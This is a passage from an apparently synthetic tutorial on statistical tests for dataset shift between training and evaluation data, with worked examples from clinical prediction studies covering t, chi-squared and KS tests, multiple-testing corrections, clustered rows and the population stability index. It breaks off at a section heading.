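# Testing whether training and evaluation data come from the same distribution

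## What is compared, and what a statistical test can say

A predictive model estimates an unknown outcome from recorded features. For example, it might use a patient's age, blood pressure and coma score to estimate whether the patient will die within a month. Researchers fit the model on one set of examples, the training data (also called development or derivation data in medical papers), and then score its predictions on another set, the evaluation data. Many also compare the two sets with statistical tests, usually one feature at a time. When no test finds a significant difference, they often conclude that the datasets are alike. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on what the tests compare and what a non-significant result means.

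### Why a score depends on the data behind it

A model's score on its own training data is a poor guide to its quality. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, using records from CRASH-2, a clinical trial in which 3,089 of 20,207 trauma patients died within 28 days. They fitted regression models on samples of 200 to 10,000 patients, using four clinical predictors and ten columns of pure noise, and scored each model on the patients it was fitted to. They measured the c statistic, which is the same as the AUROC or AUC for a yes-or-no outcome. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 when every patient who died had a higher predicted risk than every patient who lived. A model fitted on the whole trial reached 0.815. On small samples the scores ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and were much too high on average, because a model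 with many predictors and few patients fits chance patterns in its sample along with the real one. This is called overfitting, and it is the reason for keeping evaluation data separate from training data.

Separate evaluation data remove that flattery, but the score still belongs to a particular population. Let L(y, f(x)) be the error that a model f makes on an example with features x and outcome y. The model's expected error is

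R = ∫ L(y, f(x)) p(x, y) dx dy,

an average over the distribution p from which the examples come. Nothing in the model has to change for R to change; a new p is enough. An evaluation score estimates R for whatever distribution produced the evaluation data, so it predicts later performance only as far as the later data resemble them.

Medical prediction models often perform worse at new hospitals. In *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025) collected 572 studies of machine-learning models that warn of a patient's deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 of the studies had tested the model at a hospital that contributed no training data. In those tests, the AUROC fell by 0.037 on average, and by more than 0.05 in about half of the cases. The average is rough because it pools very different outcomes and because two American databases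 appear in 70 of the 84 studies. Individual changes ranged from a loss of 0.391 to a gain of 0.140, and Rockenschaub and colleagues took the larger gains, too, as a sign that the patients differed. The scoping review *Machine Learning for Intraoperative Bleeding Prediction in Patients Undergoing Surgery* describes a model with an AUC of 0.85 on internal data, 0.80 on external data, and 0.63 when another team tested it across several countries.

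### Where evaluation data come from

Researchers can obtain evaluation data in three ways, and their choice strongly affects how likely the data are to come from a different distribution than the training data.

In a random split, researchers shuffle one dataset and set part of it aside for scoring. Cross-validation repeats this so that every example is set aside in turn. Because examples are assigned at random, both parts come from the same distribution. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) points out that there is therefore no dataset shift, meaning no difference between the distributions behind the two sets. A significance test on the two parts is slightly odd, because researchers already know the answer, and any difference it finds is due to chance unless the shuffling went wrong. Collins and colleagues object to the common practice of calling the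 two parts "independent" because, although no patient appears in both, both come from the same source. They advise against random splits in general, because splitting a small dataset leaves too few patients for either fitting or scoring, and because researchers may be tempted to reshuffle until they get a score they like.

Splitting data by time or site may give the training and evaluation sets different distributions. The fertility-treatment study *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models* trained a model on 6,166 treatment cycles from January 2019 to December 2022 and tested it on 1,607 cycles from January 2023 to June 2024, to imitate use on future patients. Clinics' methods and the people who come for treatment can change in such a period, so a shift is possible even though both sets come from the same records. A British team split data by site to test a model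 that predicts deterioration in adults with covid-19. They held out one of nine UK regions at a time, fitted the model on the other eight, and found c statistics between 0.75 and 0.77 in every region. Collins and colleagues prefer this rotation to a single split, which withholds data that the final model could have used.

A fully external dataset is collected separately, at another hospital or in another country, perhaps with other instruments and another definition of the outcome. A shift is normally expected here. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* explains that patient populations and measurement procedures vary and change over time. Results on one external dataset are therefore weak evidence about the next place. *Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) adds that researchers often choose external data for convenience, when they should choose data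 that match the population and setting in which doctors will use the model.

To predict later performance, the evaluation data need to resemble the patients the model will be used on, who may or may not resemble those in the training data. A good score on an external dataset shows that the result is reproducible if the dataset closely matches the training data, and that the model transports to other populations if it does not. The second claim is usually more interesting. A researcher who correctly reports "no difference" between the training data and an external dataset is therefore also reporting a less demanding evaluation of the model.

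### P, Q and the kinds of shift

Let P be the distribution behind the training data and Q the distribution behind the evaluation data. The question is whether P = Q, rather than whether the two samples match, because samples will differ somewhat even when they come from the same distribution.

Each example has features X and an outcome Y, so P is a joint distribution, which covers all of these together. It splits into two factors:

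P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) × P(X).

P(X) describes which kinds of examples occur and how often. P(Y|X), the probability of Y given X, describes how the outcome depends on the features. Q splits in the same way. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) proposed "dataset shift" as the general term for any difference between the two joint distributions, after finding six other names for it in the literature. They also sorted shifts by which factor changes and illustrated each type with a single feature x and two classes, 0 and 1.

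Covariate shift means that P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a camera system trained on daytime images and used at night. Brightness and contrast change, but what counts as a pedestrian does not. In a numerical example, the training values of x cluster around −2 and 2, and the evaluation values around −1 and 1. In both sets, class 1 is very unlikely when x is well below zero and very likely when x is well above it. More of the evaluation examples lie near zero, where the classes are hard to tell apart, so even a model that has learned this rule perfectly will make more mistakes on them.

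Label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, means that the share of each outcome changes while the features within each outcome group stay the same. A disease may be more common at the second hospital but cause the same symptoms at both. In the example, class 1 makes up 50% of the training data and 70% of the evaluation data. Within each class, x follows the same bell curve in both datasets, centred on 2 for class 1 and on −2 for class 0. P(Y|X) still changes. At x = 0, halfway between the curves, an example has a 50% chance of belonging to class 1 in the training data and a 70% chance in the evaluation data.

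Conditional shift, or concept shift, is a change in P(Y|X). In its pure form, P(X) stays the same. For example, if surgical technique improves, patients of the same age and blood pressure could survive more often than the training data would suggest. In the numerical example, the distribution of x does not change, but class 1 moves from the positive side to the middle, with class 0 at both ends. A model fitted to the old rule then predicts badly, and the features alone do not reveal the change.

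P(X) and P(Y|X) can also change at the same time. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought this was rarer than the pure types of shift, and too hard to correct. But it seems unlikely to be rare in data from another hospital, where both the patients and their treatment differ. Terms also vary between papers, and at least one uses "covariate shift" for a change in P(Y|X), which most others hold fixed under that term.

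*A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2023) measures each shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when two distributions are the same. The divergence between the joint distributions equals the divergence between P(X) and Q(X) plus the average divergence between P(Y|X) and Q(Y|X). P = Q therefore requires both terms to be zero, and finding that the features match does not show that the second is zero. Many tests for shift examine only the features, often because outcomes are unavailable. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) studies shift detection in this common situation, where the new data arrive without outcomes and one can only test whether P(X) = Q(X). Since X usually stands for many features, this test has to consider them together, because two datasets can match on each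 feature separately but differ in how the features combine.

### What a test result means

Suppose the training data cover 200 patients from one hospital, with a mean age of 61, and the evaluation data cover 200 patients from another, with a mean age of 63. In both datasets, the standard deviation of age is 12 years. The two-year gap might reflect a difference between the two populations, or only chance variation in which patients came in.

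A two-sample test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the two populations have the same mean age, and calculates what differences chance alone would produce. The gap between two such sample means has a standard error of 12 × √(2/200) = 1.2 years, so the observed gap is about 1.7 standard errors from zero. If the null hypothesis is true, a gap at least that large in either direction occurs about 10% of the time, and this 10% is the p-value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability that the test statistic would be at least as large as its observed value if every assumption of the statistical model, including the null hypothesis, were correct. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

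Researchers compare the p-value with a significance level, a threshold, usually 0.05, that they should fix before seeing the data. If the p-value is at or below the threshold, they reject the null hypothesis and call the result significant. With a p-value of 0.10, the two hospitals show "no significant difference" in age.

This procedure can go wrong in two ways. A Type I error, or false alarm, occurs when the populations have the same mean age but the test rejects anyway. The significance level caps how often this happens over many repetitions, at 5% for a level of 0.05. A Type II error, or miss, occurs when the mean ages differ but the test fails to reject. Power is the probability that the test rejects when a difference of a given size exists. It grows with the size of the difference and the number of patients. For a true gap of two years between these hospitals, power is a little under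 40%, so most studies of this size would miss the gap.

A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis that the mean ages are equal, provided that the test's other assumptions hold. (If the same patient fills several rows of a dataset, for instance, the usual calculation treats the rows as separate people and the p-value comes out too small.) A small p-value is also evidence against P = Q, because identical distributions have identical means. A large p-value does not establish that the mean ages are equal, and even if they were, the distributions could still differ in the spread of ages or in any other feature.

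The example shows why. A test of the hypothesis that the second population is four years older also gives a p-value of 0.10, because the observed gap of two years lies midway between zero and four. For a hypothesized gap of three years, the p-value is about 0.40. The data therefore fit a three-year difference better than no difference, yet the result is still reported as "no significant difference". *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), which sets out the position of the American Statistical Association, notes more generally that many other hypotheses may fit the data as well as the null hypothesis or better. The statistics note *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* made the same point about clinical trials, which doctors called "negative" when they had only failed to find evidence of a difference.

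People still make this mistake despite the warnings. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and clinicians read statistical results. In research on Australian university students, 39% took a non-significant result to mean "no effect". The share fell to 13% when the students saw a confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. For the two hospitals, the 95% interval puts the second population anywhere from 0.4 years younger to 4.4 years older.

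## Testing one feature at a time

Medical papers usually compare training and evaluation data in a table of baseline characteristics, with one row per feature. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) include a typical table in *A clinical prediction model for schizophrenia based on machine learning algorithms*. Their model uses routine blood tests to separate people with a first episode of schizophrenia from healthy people. They fitted it on 275 people, set aside another 119 from the same source at random, and collected an external dataset of 356 people at another branch of the same Shanghai hospital. The table covers 20 features (sex, age and 18 blood measurements), with asterisks where a dataset differs significantly from the training data.

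To make such a table, a researcher first puts both datasets into the same form, with one row per person, one column per feature, and the same units and category names. Each feature then has two lists of values, one from each dataset. The researcher compares the lists with a two-sample test that suits the feature, usually a t-test or a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test for numbers and a chi-squared test for categories. The test reduces the two lists to a single number, the test statistic, which the researcher uses to calculate a p-value. Repeating this for every feature produces a column of p-values.

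Cleaning the data before testing can change the result. Jin and colleagues removed outliers with a standard rule that discards values far outside the middle half of the data. This keeps outliers from distorting a model, but it can also remove real differences between the datasets at the extremes.

### Comparing means: the t-test

Let the training data contain n values of a feature, with mean x̄₁ and standard deviation s₁, and let the evaluation data contain m values, with mean x̄₂ and standard deviation s₂. Welch's t-test divides the difference between the means by its standard error:

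t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n + s₂²/m).

Student's older version assumes that both populations have the same variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Its p-values can be wrong when they do not, so Welch's version is the safer choice for datasets from different places. The p-value is the probability that a t-distribution produces a value at least as far from zero as t. This distribution is a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution. Its exact shape depends on a number called the degrees of freedom, which for Welch's test is

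ν = (a + b)² / (a²/(n − 1) + b²/(m − 1)), where a = s₁²/n and b = s₂²/m.

Once ν passes about 100, the two curves are almost identical, and a t beyond about ±1.96 gives p < 0.05. The feature itself doesn't have to follow a bell curve, because averages of many independent values approximately do. The approximation is poor for small samples of a very skewed feature.

The mean age is 38.70 years (standard deviation 10.79) in Jin and colleagues' training data and 37.90 years (standard deviation 8.55) in the external dataset. The means differ by 0.80 years, and the standard error is √(10.79²/275 + 8.55²/356) = 0.79 years. This gives t = 1.01 with 511 degrees of freedom, and p = 0.31. Jin and colleagues do not name the test behind their asterisks, but they put none beside age, which is consistent with this result.

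Ages are more spread out in the training data, with a variance of 116.4 compared with 73.1 in the external dataset, a ratio of 1.59. An F-test calculates how often chance alone would produce a ratio that far from 1, and here it gives a p-value of about 0.00004. The test is very sensitive to its assumption that the data are normally distributed, because heavy tails make sample variances vary more. But the ages would need very heavy tails to explain this result. Kurtosis, a measure of tail weight, is 3 for a normal distribution and would have to be nearly 10 before the ratio stopped being significant at the 0.05 level.

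The two test results are compatible because the tests have different null hypotheses about the same ages. A t-test uses the standard deviations only to estimate the precision of the sample means, so a wider spread enlarges the denominator and makes rejection less likely. If both sets of ages followed normal curves with the reported means and standard deviations, 2.4% of the training population would be over 60, compared with 0.5% of the external population. A model fitted on the training data would have learned from older people who are rare in the external dataset.

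Jin and colleagues' table contains an even clearer case. They assembled a further dataset of 449 people to test whether the model could tell schizophrenia from depression. Its mean age is 38.82, almost the same as in the training data, so Welch's test gives p = 0.91. But its standard deviation is 17.08, which makes the variance 2.5 times that of the training data.

Showing that two mean ages are close requires an equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is that the means differ by at least a stated margin.

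For skewed features, medical researchers often replace the t-test with the Mann–Whitney test (also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test). It pools the two datasets, ranks all the values and compares the ranks to test whether values in one dataset tend to be larger than those in the other. Like the t-test, it can miss a difference in spread around the same centre.

### Comparing proportions: the chi-squared test

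A chi-squared test takes a table of counts with one row for each dataset and one column for each category. For every cell, the researcher works out the count to expect if both datasets had the same proportions:

E = (row total × column total) / grand total.

The statistic adds up the squared gaps between the observed counts O and the expected counts E, each divided by E:

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

If two datasets come from the same distribution over C categories, X² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom. The approximation is rough when some expected counts are very small.

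Jin and colleagues' training data contain 104 men and 171 women, and the external dataset contains 141 men and 215 women. Men make up 245 of the 631 people overall, so the expected number of men in the training data is 275 × 245/631 = 106.8. The observed number is 2.8 lower, and the other three counts also differ from their expected values by 2.8. These differences give X² = 0.21 with one degree of freedom, and p = 0.65.

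The chi-squared test can detect a change in any category's share, but it ignores the order of the categories. Swapping the columns for stage I and stage IV cancer leaves X² unchanged. If patients at a second hospital tend to have slightly more advanced disease, the test treats this as a set of unrelated small changes, and a test that uses the order will usually have more power.

Researchers sometimes divide a numeric feature into categories to use this test, but doing so hides any difference within a category. If the ages in Jin and colleagues' data were normally distributed, dividing people at age 40 would put 55% of the training population and 60% of the external population in the younger group. Samples with exactly those proportions would give p = 0.22, and the comparison would no longer reflect the difference in spread.

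### Comparing whole distributions: the KS test

The KS test compares cumulative distributions. Let F(x) be the share of training values at or below x, and G(x) the same share for the evaluation data. Plotted against x, each function climbs in steps from 0 to 1. The KS statistic is the largest vertical gap between them:

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|.

To obtain a p-value, the researcher scales D by the sample sizes, λ = √(nm/(n + m)) × D. With no shift and large samples, λ follows the Kolmogorov distribution, for which *Distinguishing indistinguishable attractors* (2026) gives the series

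p = 2 × (e^(−2λ²) − e^(−8λ²) + e^(−18λ²) − …).

The first term usually dominates. The formula becomes accurate only slowly as samples grow, so software often adjusts it. *Harbormaster* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for ship data, replaces √(nm/(n + m)) with a slightly larger number that improves the approximation in small samples. At the 0.05 level, the test rejects when λ exceeds about 1.36.

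Because D depends on the whole curve, the KS test can detect differences in centre, spread or shape, but its sensitivity to a particular kind of difference may be low. For normal curves with the means and standard deviations in Jin and colleagues' age data, the largest gap would be 0.078, at about age 46, with roughly 76% of the training population and 84% of the external population younger than that. With 275 and 356 people, D must exceed 0.109 for rejection, so the test would miss the difference more often than not. Each dataset would need about 600 people for a gap of 0.078 to reach the threshold. An F-test has much more power here because it tests only for a difference in variance.

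Based on simulations, *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) similarly recommends KS tests for a suspected change in the mean and other distance measures for a change in variance. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, also warns that the KS test typically has less power than parametric tests, which assume a particular form of distribution, and that it is unstable in small samples.

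Differences confined to a few extreme values are particularly hard for the KS test to detect, because D cannot exceed the share of values that have moved, apart from chance variation. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 evaluation records contain the age 999, a code for "unknown", and that the datasets otherwise match. These records can create a gap of only 0.01, well below the threshold of 0.061 for two samples of 1,000. But they also raise the mean by almost 10 years, which a t-test detects (t is about 3.1, p = 0.002).

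The KS test also needs values with a natural order. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of how a customer applied for a loan, which could be in a branch, online, by phone or after a marketing call. Calculating cumulative shares means putting these categories in an arbitrary order, and D depends on the order chosen. The result of a chi-squared test doesn't.

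For large shifts, the choice of test hardly matters. Arginine, an amino acid and one of the six blood measurements in Jin and colleagues' final model, has a median of 17.73 μg/mL in the training data and 8.27 in the external dataset. The middle half of the values runs from 14.25 to 21.23 in the training data and from 6.66 to 10.60 in the external dataset. At any point between 10.60 and 14.25, at least 75% of the external values but no more than about 25% of the training values lie below. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D is therefore at least about 0.5, and p is below 10⁻³⁰. The table has no asterisk beside this figure, although it is the largest shift in the column.

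### Many features, many chances of a false alarm

If nothing has shifted, the chance that none of K independent tests rejects at the 0.05 level is 0.95^K, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^K.

When no feature has shifted, testing each one at the 0.05 level gives a 23% chance of at least one false alarm for 5 independent features, 64% for 20 and over 99% for 100. Jin and colleagues compared 20 features and found a significant difference in their external dataset for only one, triglycerides, a type of blood fat. Its median was 1.12 mmol/L in the training data and 1.23 in the external dataset. Twenty tests produce one false alarm on average when there is no shift, so this single difference is weak evidence that the distributions differ.

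The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 features, a researcher reports a shift in a feature only when its p-value is below 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. For independent features, that chance is 1 − 0.9975²⁰, or 4.9%. Rabanser and colleagues used this correction to combine KS tests because it is valid however the features depend on one another.

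The stricter threshold reduces power. In the example of two hospitals with 200 patients each and a true gap of two years in mean age, power falls from a little under 40% at a threshold of 0.05 to about 9% at 0.0025. To detect the gap 80% of the time, each hospital would need about 570 patients at the ordinary threshold and about 1,080 at the corrected one. Adding 19 unchanged features therefore makes a real shift in age much harder to find. This gives a researcher who hopes to report "no significant difference" a perverse incentive to test more features, since correcting for them makes that result more likely for each one.

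A multiple-testing correction reduces power only slightly when shifts are large, but a great deal when they are near the limit of what the test can detect. In *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, Ba (2026) simulated 20 features, five of them shifted, with 1,000 rows in each dataset, and reported that the Bonferroni correction cut the share of shifted features detected from 99.8% to 61.2%. That loss looks far too large. A test that detects a shift 99.8% of the time at a significance level of 0.05 has a statistic centred almost five standard errors from zero, and Ba's own power formula implies that it should still detect the shift about 97% of the time at the corrected level of 0.0025.

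Ba recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead, which is less strict. The researcher sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k/K, and rejects the null hypothesis for the k smallest. With 20 features, the threshold is still 0.0025 for the smallest p-value, but it rises to 0.005 for the second smallest, 0.0075 for the third, and so on. For independent tests, this limits the expected share of false alarms among the rejections to 5%. The procedure suits a researcher who wants a list of features to investigate and can tolerate a few wrong entries.

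Real features are rarely independent. In Jin and colleagues' table, total cholesterol includes LDL and HDL cholesterol, which have their own rows, and total protein includes albumin. Tests on such features tend to give false alarms together, so the chance of at least one is usually below 64%, and a Bonferroni threshold is stricter than necessary. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt, 2021) describes an extreme case, in which a model predicts one of two classes and its two probabilities always add up to 1. Testing both is really one test, but the correction still halves the threshold.

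Their remedy is to find the threshold by experiment. They split the training data at random into two parts, ran the shift test on the pair, and repeated this 100 times to see which p-values occur without any shift. The 5% quantile of those p-values becomes the new threshold. It automatically accounts for the correlations, but it is imprecise because, with 100 splits, it depends on only about the five smallest p-values.

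### Several rows from one patient

All these tests assume independent observations. Medical datasets often break this assumption, because one patient may contribute several images, visits or blood samples. Suppose every patient in the two-hospital example had made four visits, and a researcher compared 800 rows from each hospital. The two-year gap in mean age would stay the same, but the formula would give a standard error of 12 × √(2/800) = 0.6 years instead of 1.2. The gap would be 3.3 standard errors from zero, and the p-value would fall from 0.10 to 0.0009 with no new patients. If the two populations had the same mean age, this test would raise a false alarm about 33% of the time instead of 5%.

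Age is the worst case, because it is practically the same in all of a patient's rows. Other features vary within a patient. Aarts, Dolan and colleagues (2015), in *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect*, measure the similarity of rows from one cluster, here a patient, with the intracluster correlation:

ICC = variance between clusters / (variance between clusters + variance within clusters).

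The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0 when rows from one patient are no more alike than rows from different patients, and 1 when rows from the same patient are identical. With k rows per patient, the true variance of a dataset's mean is 1 + (k − 1) × ICC times the value given by the usual formula for independent rows. For five images per patient and an ICC of 0.5, the factor is 3, and a t-test at the 0.05 level gives false alarms about 26% of the time.

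Liebenberg, Craig and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a false alarm in *Structure-preserving multivariate hypothesis testing for mass spectrometry imaging and single-cell data*. They took 11 samples of cancerous tissue, with molecules measured at each pixel of a tissue slice, and randomly labelled five as "normal" (1,826 pixels) and six as "cancer" (4,996 pixels), so there could be no systematic difference between the groups. A t-test on the level of one fat molecule gave p = 0.00000096 when it treated each pixel as a separate observation, and p = 0.78 when it used the average for each patient.

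Very small studies can go wrong in the same way. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* describes a researcher who takes ten measurements on each of two rats and compares them with a population mean of 50. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives p = 0.00000027, while counting only the two rats as independent gives p = 0.287.

The simplest remedy is to average each patient's rows and test the averages, but this discards the variation within patients. A multilevel model keeps all the rows and estimates the variation between and within patients separately. Aarts and colleagues prefer it because it uses all the information and has the most power. Liebenberg and colleagues used a block permutation test. They shuffled the "normal" and "cancer" labels many times, always moving all of a sample's pixels together, and recalculated the difference between the groups each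 time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produced a difference at least as large as the observed one. For their artificial groups it was 0.85. The same method can compare training and evaluation data if the researcher shuffles whole patients between them.

Sometimes the same cluster contributes to both datasets, as when the same hospitals supply training data from 2022 and evaluation data from 2024. In simulations of this design, Aarts and colleagues found false alarm rates of up to about 20–50% when the difference between the two conditions varied from cluster to cluster and the analysis ignored that variation. When clusters varied only in their overall level, ignoring that variation could instead reduce power, making a real shift between the two periods easier to miss.

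### The population stability index

Banks and other companies that monitor models in use often skip the p-value and calculate a measure of how far a feature has moved. Lenders want an early warning because they may have to wait a year to learn whether a group of borrowers repaid. The measure they use most is the population stability index (PSI). For a feature with r categories, or a numeric feature cut into r bins, let pⱼ be the share of the training data in bin j and qⱼ the share of the new data. Then

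PSI = Σ (qⱼ − pⱼ) × ln(qⱼ/pⱼ).

Each term is zero when the shares match and positive when they differ. By a rule of thumb from credit scoring, a total below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one.

Unlike a p-value, these thresholds do not depend on the sample size. When nothing has shifted, nm/(n + m) × PSI follows approximately a chi-squared distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom, a result that Ba credits to Yurdakul and Naranjo. For the sex ratio in Jin and colleagues' data, the PSI between the training and external data is 0.00135, and multiplying it by 275 × 356/631 gives 0.21, the same as X² from the chi-squared test. Some analysts use m × PSI, which is correct only if the training proportions are known exactly. Otherwise, with five bins and two samples of equal size, it raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 32%.

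The chi-squared result makes it possible to translate the rule of thumb into error rates. For a feature with ten bins:

| Rows in each dataset | Chance that PSI exceeds 0.1 with no shift | PSI needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83% | 0.34 |
| 200 | 35% | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | below 0.001% | 0.034 |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 0.0034 |

In small samples, PSI crosses the thresholds mostly because of noise. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, drew daily batches from an unchanging dataset of census records with 14 features and raised an alarm when PSI passed 0.2. Alarms occurred on all 30 days with 50 rows per batch, on an average of 29 days with 100 rows, on 1.6 days with 200, and on almost none with more. This is roughly what one would expect, because even without a shift, PSI averages about 0.18 for ten bins and a batch of 50, and many features could trigger an alarm.

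In large samples, it is the p-value that is too sensitive. Du Pisanie and colleagues consider a bank whose customers were 50% male when it built its model and 50.5% male in a later sample of 100,000. Treating the original proportion as exact, they obtained p = 0.0015 from a KS test, although few lenders would care about such a change. The PSI is 0.0001, a thousandth of the lowest threshold.

Nearly empty bins can also inflate PSI. If a bin contains training data but no new data, the logarithm makes PSI infinite. *Harbormaster* avoids this by setting every share to at least one in a million, but then a bin that held 10% of the training data and none of the new data adds 1.15 to the index, more than four times the threshold for a substantial change. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that a single bin can dominate the total in this way. It also derives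 a standard error for PSI, which lets analysts test for a shift without fixed thresholds.

Some monitoring systems combine the two approaches. *Harbormaster* reports a shift in a feature when PSI is at least 0.25, or when PSI is at least 0.1 and a KS test gives p < 0.05. For PSI values between 0.1 and 0.25, the change must therefore be both large enough to matter and unlikely to be due to chance. At 0.25 or above, the KS test is not required, so a small batch can still set off an alarm by chance.

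## What a non-significant result establishes

The meaning of a large p-value depends on how the researchers obtained their evaluation data. If they split one dataset at random, the null hypothesis is true by design, so the p-value reflects only chance differences between the two parts. If they used an external dataset, the distributions almost certainly differ to some degree, and a large p-value may mean only that the datasets were too small to show the difference.

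### Random splits

Because both parts of a random split come from one distribution, the p-value of a valid test is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. At a 0.05 threshold, about one feature in twenty will show a significant difference by chance, however large the dataset is.

Many medical papers nevertheless present such tables as evidence. In *Construction and internal–external validation of a machine learning-based risk prediction model*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2026) predicted drug-resistant infections in intensive-care patients with severe lung disease. They randomly divided 1,018 patients into 712 for training and 306 for evaluation, and compared the two groups on 47 variables. Only a history of heart attack differed significantly (p = 0.049), which they read as "indicating satisfactory randomization". If the variables were independent, a properly random split would produce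 two or three significant differences on average. It would produce at most one about 31% of the time and four or more about 21% of the time, so neither result would be much evidence about whether the randomisation was sound.

Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of a nomogram-based prediction model*, randomly split 7,060 intensive-care patients from two Chinese hospitals into two parts. They found no significant difference in any of 22 characteristics, which they described as "confirming the comparability of the cohorts". But the random split is what made the parts comparable, and they would have been just as comparable if two of the differences had been significant. This kind of comparability also does not extend to other hospitals. When Jiang and colleagues held out each hospital in turn, they reported an average AUC of 0.535, against 0.789 on the random evaluation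 set. They put the drop at 9.5%, which does not match these figures, so the size of the loss is uncertain. A balance table could not have revealed the loss, because both hospitals contributed patients to both parts.

Some researchers also get the logic of the test wrong. *A machine learning-based prediction of hospital mortality in mechanically ventilated ICU patients* states that if the p-values were above 0.05, "we could reject the null hypothesis" and conclude that the test set was notably different. This is backwards, because a p-value above 0.05 means the null hypothesis is not rejected. *Establishment and Implementation of Potential Fluid Therapy Balance Strategies*, a study of sepsis treatment, used a threshold of 0.01 and reported no significant difference in any of 27 features, although one of them, diastolic blood pressure, had p = 0.0144. A strict threshold is cautious when a researcher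 wants to claim that two groups differ, but it makes it easier to claim that they are alike. The first three rows of the study's table also give identical p-values for the comparisons with the test set and the validation set. For mean blood pressure, p is 0.1320 both times, although the medians differ from the training median by 0.9 in one case and 4.6 in the other, so someone probably copied one column into the other.

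In *Are statistical tests really needed to compare training and validation sets*, an editorial in the medical journal *CHEST*, Jin, Gönen and Kattan (2025) argue that researchers should stop running these tests. For random splits, they reason that any significant result is likely to be a false positive. For external datasets, they argue that a significant difference has no bearing on how well the model performs, which researchers should measure directly. In both cases, they still recommend describing the data.

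The argument about random splits is correct as long as the split really was random, and the best reason to run the check is that sometimes it wasn't. The statistician Stephen Senn criticised tests of this kind in clinical trials in 1994. *Misunderstandings between experimentalists and observationalists about causal inference* (Imai, King and Stuart, 2008) quotes a passage in which he accepted them for one purpose only, to examine the randomisation process itself. A significant result should then lead to the conclusion that someone manipulated the allocation or made a mistake. The same applies to datasets, where a programmer may forget to shuffle a file sorted by date or join the wrong column to one of the two parts.

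*Determinants of image quality in transthoracic echocardiography* (Bana, Grafton-Clarke and colleagues, 2026) uses 70,597 heart ultrasound scans from one English hospital, and describes their division into 40,000 for training and 30,597 for evaluation as random. Yet inpatients made up 12% of the training data and 34% of the evaluation data, and the mean ages were 66.8 and 60.0 years. In a random split of this size, the difference in the share of inpatients would have a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. The observed difference of 22 points is about 69 standard errors, which chance cannot explain. All 15 characteristics in the paper's table have p-values below 0.05. The paper does not comment on these results, but the most likely explanation is that the split followed the order of the records or some other non-random rule.

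In a second case, *Evaluation of coronary heart disease risk prediction* (Xiong, Cao and colleagues, 2026) randomly split its records into 4,418 for training and 1,894 for internal evaluation. One table gives the share with high blood pressure as 71.5% in the training data and 28.0% in the evaluation data (p < 0.001), but two other tables give 28.5% for the training data. Someone apparently swapped the "yes" and "no" labels in one column. With the labels corrected, p is about 0.69. The low p-value correctly indicated a problem, but nobody acted on it.

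Gu and colleagues did not test their external dataset, which came from another hospital, against the training data. Mean blood oxygen saturation is 24.37% in the external dataset, against 95.38% in the original data, and a patient could not survive long at that level. Mean haemoglobin is 130.70, against 11.04, almost certainly because one hospital recorded grams per litre and the other grams per decilitre. Both features are among the model's eight predictors. Gu and colleagues did compare external patients with and without resistant infections, and found no significant difference in oxygen saturation (p = 0.671). Comparing the means of the two datasets would have been enough to reveal errors this large.

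Splitting errors can also be subtle. For instance, Rabanser and colleagues detected a difference between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits.

Counting significant rows is a poor way to look for faults. In *Striking the Right Balance*, Kerwin, Rostom and Sterck (2024) simulated experiments that randomly assigned 500 people, each with 50 independent features, to two groups. They applied a rule, used by some economists, that diagnoses a problem when more than 10% of the tests are significant at the 0.10 level. The rule raised a false alarm in 37% of the simulations, because the share of significant tests varies from sample to sample and exceeds 10% nearly half the time even with perfect tests. A better approach is to look for p-values far smaller than a table with that many variables would normally contain. With 47 variables, a Bonferroni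 threshold of about 0.001 would pass Gu and colleagues' split and flag Bana and colleagues'.

A truly random split makes the null hypothesis exactly true, so even a difference too small to affect a model is strong evidence of a faulty splitting procedure if its p-value is 10⁻¹⁰.

### Splitting again until every p-value is large

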